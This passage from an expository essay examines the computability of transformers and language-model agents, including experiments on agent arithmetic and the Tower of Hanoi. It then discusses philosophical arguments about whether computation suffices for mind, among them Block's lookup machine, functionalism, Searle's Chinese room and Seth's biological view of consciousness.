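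Another method keeps all the unread text in a queue. At each step, the model reads a few tokens at the front, and the system deletes the first one and adds the model's new token to the back. The queue never gets longer than the original input, and the system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length. If the system can add two tokens per step, the queue can grow. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is enough to simulate every Turing machine, even if the system reads only two tokens per step.

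A model can also read from and write to an external memory. Schuurmans (2023) argued that this makes a fixed language model Turing-complete, and showed in tests that a real model could carry out every kind of individual step required. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for an agent with one transformer that decides whether to continue, another that works out the next step, a memory, and simple tools for copying text in and out. The agent carries out one step of a Turing machine in each round.

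They also proved that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do this alone, even with an unlimited window. Rounding eventually makes distant positions indistinguishable and turns small attention weights into 0, so the transformer cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Exact arithmetic doesn't fully solve the problem. In a transformer with one layer, changing one earlier token in a text of length n changes the output by at most a constant divided by n, and adding layers loosens this limit only by powers of log n. So when the answer depends on a single digit in a long text, the model can score the right answer only slightly higher than a wrong one.

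| System | Precision | Memory | Steps | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve net | One bit per neuron | Fixed | One per signal, plus a short delay | Regular events |
| Recurrent network with fractional weights | Unlimited | In the digits of its numbers | Unlimited | Every partial recursive function |
| Transformer with a full view of its text | Grows with log of the text's length | The whole text | Polynomial | Problems in P |
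| Transformer with a growing window | Fixed | A window of length s | Unlimited | Problems that need a tape proportional to s |
| Fixed transformer with summaries | Fixed | Fixed | Unlimited | At most regular events |
| Fixed transformer with a queue, one new token per step | Fixed | As long as the input | Unlimited | Problems that need a tape proportional to the input |
| Fixed transformer with external memory | Fixed | Unlimited | Unlimited | Every partial recursive function |

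### Why Turing-completeness is cheap

An agent that can run Python code with growing storage is Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues point out that this is true whatever model the agent uses. For example, an agent that passes each message to Python without reading it and returns the output can compute every partial recursive function, but only if somebody else writes the program. The card game Magic: The Gathering and Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, are also Turing-complete.

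The property therefore cannot distinguish a capable agent from a useless one. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In practice, agents differ in which programs they find and how reliably they carry them out, and we can learn about these differences only from experiments.

Qiao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, each with 1 to 30 operations, in two setups. In the first, the model had to answer in a single reply but could write out its reasoning. In the second, an agent worked through the expression one operation at a time. For 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, the model first picked out 5 − 1 and then, in a separate request, worked out that it is 4. A tool then wrote 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 into the memory, and the process began again. The tools did no arithmetic and gave the model no feedback on whether its answers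 were right.

On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher than that of a single reply by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air got 73% right in a single reply and 83% as an agent. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but failures to finish or to use the required format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes worse.

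The mixed result makes sense because an expression with 30 operations takes 60 requests, and one mistake spoils the answer. If each request independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole calculation succeeds only 55% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 94% of the time. The proof that the agent is Turing-complete assumes that every request succeeds.

A better-known test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out all the moves. The models solved puzzles with few disks but almost always failed with around 10 or more, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

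Critics replied that the full solutions to the largest puzzles were longer than the models' maximum output, and that the same models could write a correct program for the puzzle. The program needs three instructions: move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The objection about length is convincing for 20 disks but less so for 10, since a list of 1,023 moves would have fitted. The experiment shows that those models were unreliable at carrying out a long algorithm step by step, though they could often have written a program to do it instead.

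The models in both studies are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But any model that makes independent mistakes at a constant rate will fail on a long enough calculation unless something checks its work.

### Agents that interact

The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin objected to modeling such agents as Turing machines. A Turing machine has its whole input before it starts and gives its answer when it stops. An agent receives new input while it works, which often depends on what it has just done. For example, a driver's view of the road depends on how the driver last turned the wheel. An agent may also have no final answer to give. Wegner concluded in 1997 that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

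The first part of this is right. A function from one fixed input to one output doesn't describe a conversation. But a function can still describe each of the agent's responses, if its input is everything that the agent has received so far. Consider an agent that keeps a running total. If it receives 3, then 4, then 2, its responses are

f(3) = 3, f(3, 4) = 7, f(3, 4, 2) = 9.

The other party may have chosen the 4 only after seeing the first response, but f is the same either way. If the agent follows a program, f is partial recursive, so an ordinary Turing machine can compute every response. Goldin's own model of interaction is a Turing machine that keeps its working tape from one input to the next. A machine that starts afresh each time can produce the same responses by reprocessing the whole history, although this takes longer.

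*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists an objection similar to Landgrebe and Smith's, that nobody can compute or approximate the coupling between a system and its environment. Even if this is true, the system's own responses may still be computable.

The environment could still supply something uncomputable. Suppose the kth signal an agent receives is 1 if program k stops and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that repeats each signal will then produce a sequence that no Turing machine could produce unaided. But the agent's response function is very simple, because it only returns the latest input. The uncomputable part comes entirely from the environment, which works like the oracle in Turing's 1939 paper.

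Whether such environments exist is a question for physics. The signals alone could not settle it, because every finite list of signals is the output of some program. A person could use the same signals to answer halting questions, just as a machine could.

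## Whether computing the same function makes a mind

If a program gives the same response as a certain person to every possible history of inputs, the program and the person compute the same function. It doesn't follow that the program thinks or feels anything, because very different procedures can compute the same function.

### Two ways to multiply

One way to find 37 × 43 is to start from 0 and add 37 forty-three times. Another is to write 43 and 37 side by side, then repeatedly halve the left number, ignoring remainders, and double the right one. The product is the sum of the right-hand numbers whose left-hand partners are odd.

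| Halve | Double | Include in the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 37 | yes |
| 21 | 74 | yes |
| 10 | 148 | no |
| 5 | 296 | yes |
| 2 | 592 | no |
| 1 | 1,184 | yes |

The sum is 37 + 74 + 296 + 1,184 = 1,591.

Programs that follow these two methods compute the same function, but they differ in how long they take and how they go wrong. For two 50-digit numbers, the first needs at least 10⁴⁹ additions and the second about 165 doublings. Skipping one addition in the first method gives 1,554, while skipping the last row of the second gives 407.

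Campero and colleagues point out that the classic equivalence proofs show only that different models compute the same functions. Translating a λ-calculus program into a Turing machine preserves its inputs and outputs but usually changes its steps. So even where the Church-Turing thesis guarantees that a machine can compute what a person calculates, the machine may work quite differently from the person.

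### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the procedure that produces it. He was arguing against a definition, based on Turing's imitation game, of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block imagined programmers who give a machine a list of every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It always responds sensibly, so it counts as intelligent if intelligence is defined as the capacity to respond sensibly.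 Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the copyist can play chess. Block accepted, though, that a programmed machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own.

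The table would be far too large to build, but Block needs it only to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. A better objection is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, whereas a person could continue. Block replied that programmers can prepare a table for a test of any fixed length, and that people die too. Someone might answer that a person's way of understanding language would keep working given unlimited time and memory. Block agreed, but that answer appeals to mechanisms inside the person, which a definition based on behaviour is meant to avoid.

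Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. But if the table covers every conversation of the permitted length, the revealing behaviour must occur outside the test.

Block's example is convincing, but it rules out only one kind of procedure. He thought that Martians who processed information very differently from us could still be intelligent. But he was inclined to deny intelligence to a computer that works out a person's responses by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. The physical argument about the brain is meant to show that this kind of program is possible. His verdict on it is much less obvious, because nobody has thought of the answers in advance and the calculation has a counterpart for every step in the person's thinking. Whether those counterparts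 amount to thinking depends on what mental states are.

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. ("Function" here means a role, not a pairing of inputs with outputs.) Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates such a definition with a device that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s:

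| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 | "Odd" | S₂ |
| S₂ | 1 | "Even" | S₁ |

S₁ is whichever state makes the device respond to a 1 by outputting "Odd" and moving to a second state, where another 1 makes it output "Even" and return to S₁. S₁ might be a raised switch in one device and an empty bucket in another.

In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a state of this sort. His tables give the probabilities of an organism's next state and movements for each combination of present state and sensory input. To feel pain, an organism needs a table that includes preferences, some ability to learn and sensors that normally signal damage. It is in pain when those sensors send signals of a special kind, which it strongly prefers to avoid.

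Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis. The rival hypothesis was that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain, which would have to be the same in mammals, reptiles and octopuses. He thought it more likely that pain plays the same functional role in such different animals. His hypothesis didn't require the mind to be physical, since a body and a soul together could follow a machine table.

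Computational functionalism adds that the roles are computational. It supplies a premise that the arguments from computability lacked:

1. To have a certain mental state is to be in a state with a certain computational role.
2. A computer with the right program can be in a state with that role.
3. Therefore the computer can have that mental state.

A functionalist can still deny that Block's table machine thinks, because its states don't have the roles that a person's thoughts have.

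The Church-Turing thesis neither implies nor refutes functionalism. If pain depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, functionalism is false, but every function a clerk can calculate could still be recursive. If someone discovers an effective method for computing the halting function, the thesis is false, but pain could still be a functional role defined by a finite machine table. Inferring functionalism from the thesis would be a mistake similar to the Church-Turing fallacy.

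Functionalists also have to explain what it takes for a physical thing to follow a table. Putnam later argued that even a rock follows every finite table. If we label the rock's successive states over seven minutes S₁, S₂, S₁, S₂ and so on, it seems to have run the odd-even device. David Chalmers answered in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the causal relations among a thing's physical states must mirror the relations in the table. For example, a device that produces 9 from 3 and 3 is a multiplier only if it would also have produced 20 from 4 and 5.

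Campero and colleagues describe another puzzle that this raises. Two devices might go through exactly the same steps on a given input, but only one has an idle part that a different input would have needed. Only that device runs the program, yet it seems strange that an idle part could determine whether a device feels pain. One possible reply is that inactivity can also carry information, as it may when a neuron doesn't fire.

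### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program should answer that he didn't eat it, even though this isn't in the story.

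Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. Without his knowing it, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and what he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument is roughly this:

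1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could run any program by following its rules by hand.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The second premise uses the fact that a clerk can follow any machine's table, which is the easy direction of the equivalence between clerks and machines. The third premise is hard to deny. Searle explains it by saying that a program has "a syntax but no semantics": its rules govern the shapes of symbols, and any meaning comes from the people who write or use the program.

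An electronic gate described by Campero and colleagues illustrates the point about users. It outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true" and 0 for "false", but it computes "or" if we swap the labels. A functionalist can reply that swapping labels doesn't change which physical states lead to which, and that a mental state's role consists of those relations.

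The best-known reply to the Chinese room, the systems reply, rejects the first premise. On this view, the man is only one part of what runs the program, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, which also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside them understands. Simulation gives a reason to doubt that, because what is true of a simulated machine may not be true of the machine running it. For example, a universal machine running the addition program may be in its fiftieth state while the simulated machine is in state q₂.

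Searle anticipated a version of this response, in which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He objected that the only reason to say the second subsystem understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the question at issue. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so anyone who accepts the systems reply might have to say that stomachs understand too.

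Functionalists can exclude stomachs by requiring a particular organisation, but they then need to specify it and explain why it is enough for understanding. The systems reply therefore shows a gap in Searle's argument but does not establish that the system understands anything.

Searle accepted that computers could simulate brains, but he argued that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. He considered a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle thought this arrangement wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

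Searle accepted that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that brains can be described as running programs. He denied only that running a program is what makes them think. He allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and he left it to science to find out which physical processes have the necessary powers.

### Life or computation

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature. Seth distinguishes this from intelligence, which is about what a system can do. A good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may therefore count as intelligence, but a simulation of the brain processes behind consciousness is sure to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness.

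In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth gives a detailed argument that he says is compatible with the modest version of the physical thesis. He begins with a thought experiment that favours functionalism, in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems implausible that consciousness disappears along the way.

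Seth replies that such replacements may be impossible. He takes an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism.

Seth argues that the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive, and that emotions are closely connected to its predictions about the body's condition. Cells continually rebuild themselves, so what they do is hard to separate from what they are made of. Computers do not produce themselves, and engineers design them so that the same software can run on different hardware. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or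 living things.

Functionalists can accept the biology but dispute its relevance to consciousness. Nitric oxide may matter only because of its effects on signalling, and a digital system might reproduce those effects accurately enough. The difficulty of copying a neuron exactly doesn't show that consciousness depends on every detail. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

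*Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies to the rainstorm comparison, which Seth also uses, with the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation produces a computation. The calculator comparison therefore helps only someone who already thinks that consciousness is computation, just as the rainstorm comparison helps only someone who already thinks that it isn't.

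Experiments may not resolve this disagreement. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) treats consciousness as a "substrate-free functional property" and plans to study how models of a self arise among communicating neural networks in a simulated world. Success would show that computation can produce a system that represents itself. Concluding that the system was conscious would still require a premise like functionalism.

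### Objections that don't concern computability

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by what they are about:

| Subject | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 3 | Consciousness requires an ability that no Turing machine has |
| Procedure | 4 | Consciousness requires analogue processing |
| Physical makeup | 7 | Consciousness requires a living, self-organising system |

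Even in the first group, one objection is about the resources the computation would need, not whether it is possible. The other eleven objections could be correct even if a computer gave every response that a person would.

Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another. Its proponents describe three small devices that all count eight signals and go through the same sequence of overall states. Because their parts are connected differently, one has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third, taken as a whole, has none. If the theory is right, two systems can carry out the same computation but differ in consciousness, so computational functionalism is false.

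The classification also separates computational functionalism from the question of whether digital computers can be conscious. A functionalist might think that the necessary computations are analogue, and so deny that a digital computer can be conscious. Someone else might reject functionalism but think that suitable digital hardware could meet the additional physical requirements.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, trace much of the dispute to disagreement over which level of description matters for consciousness. They distinguish five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. Seth and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, are co-authors.

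They combine degrees of confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. In their model, evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation counts for more than evidence about its behaviour, so better conversation alone would do little to settle whether a language model is conscious.
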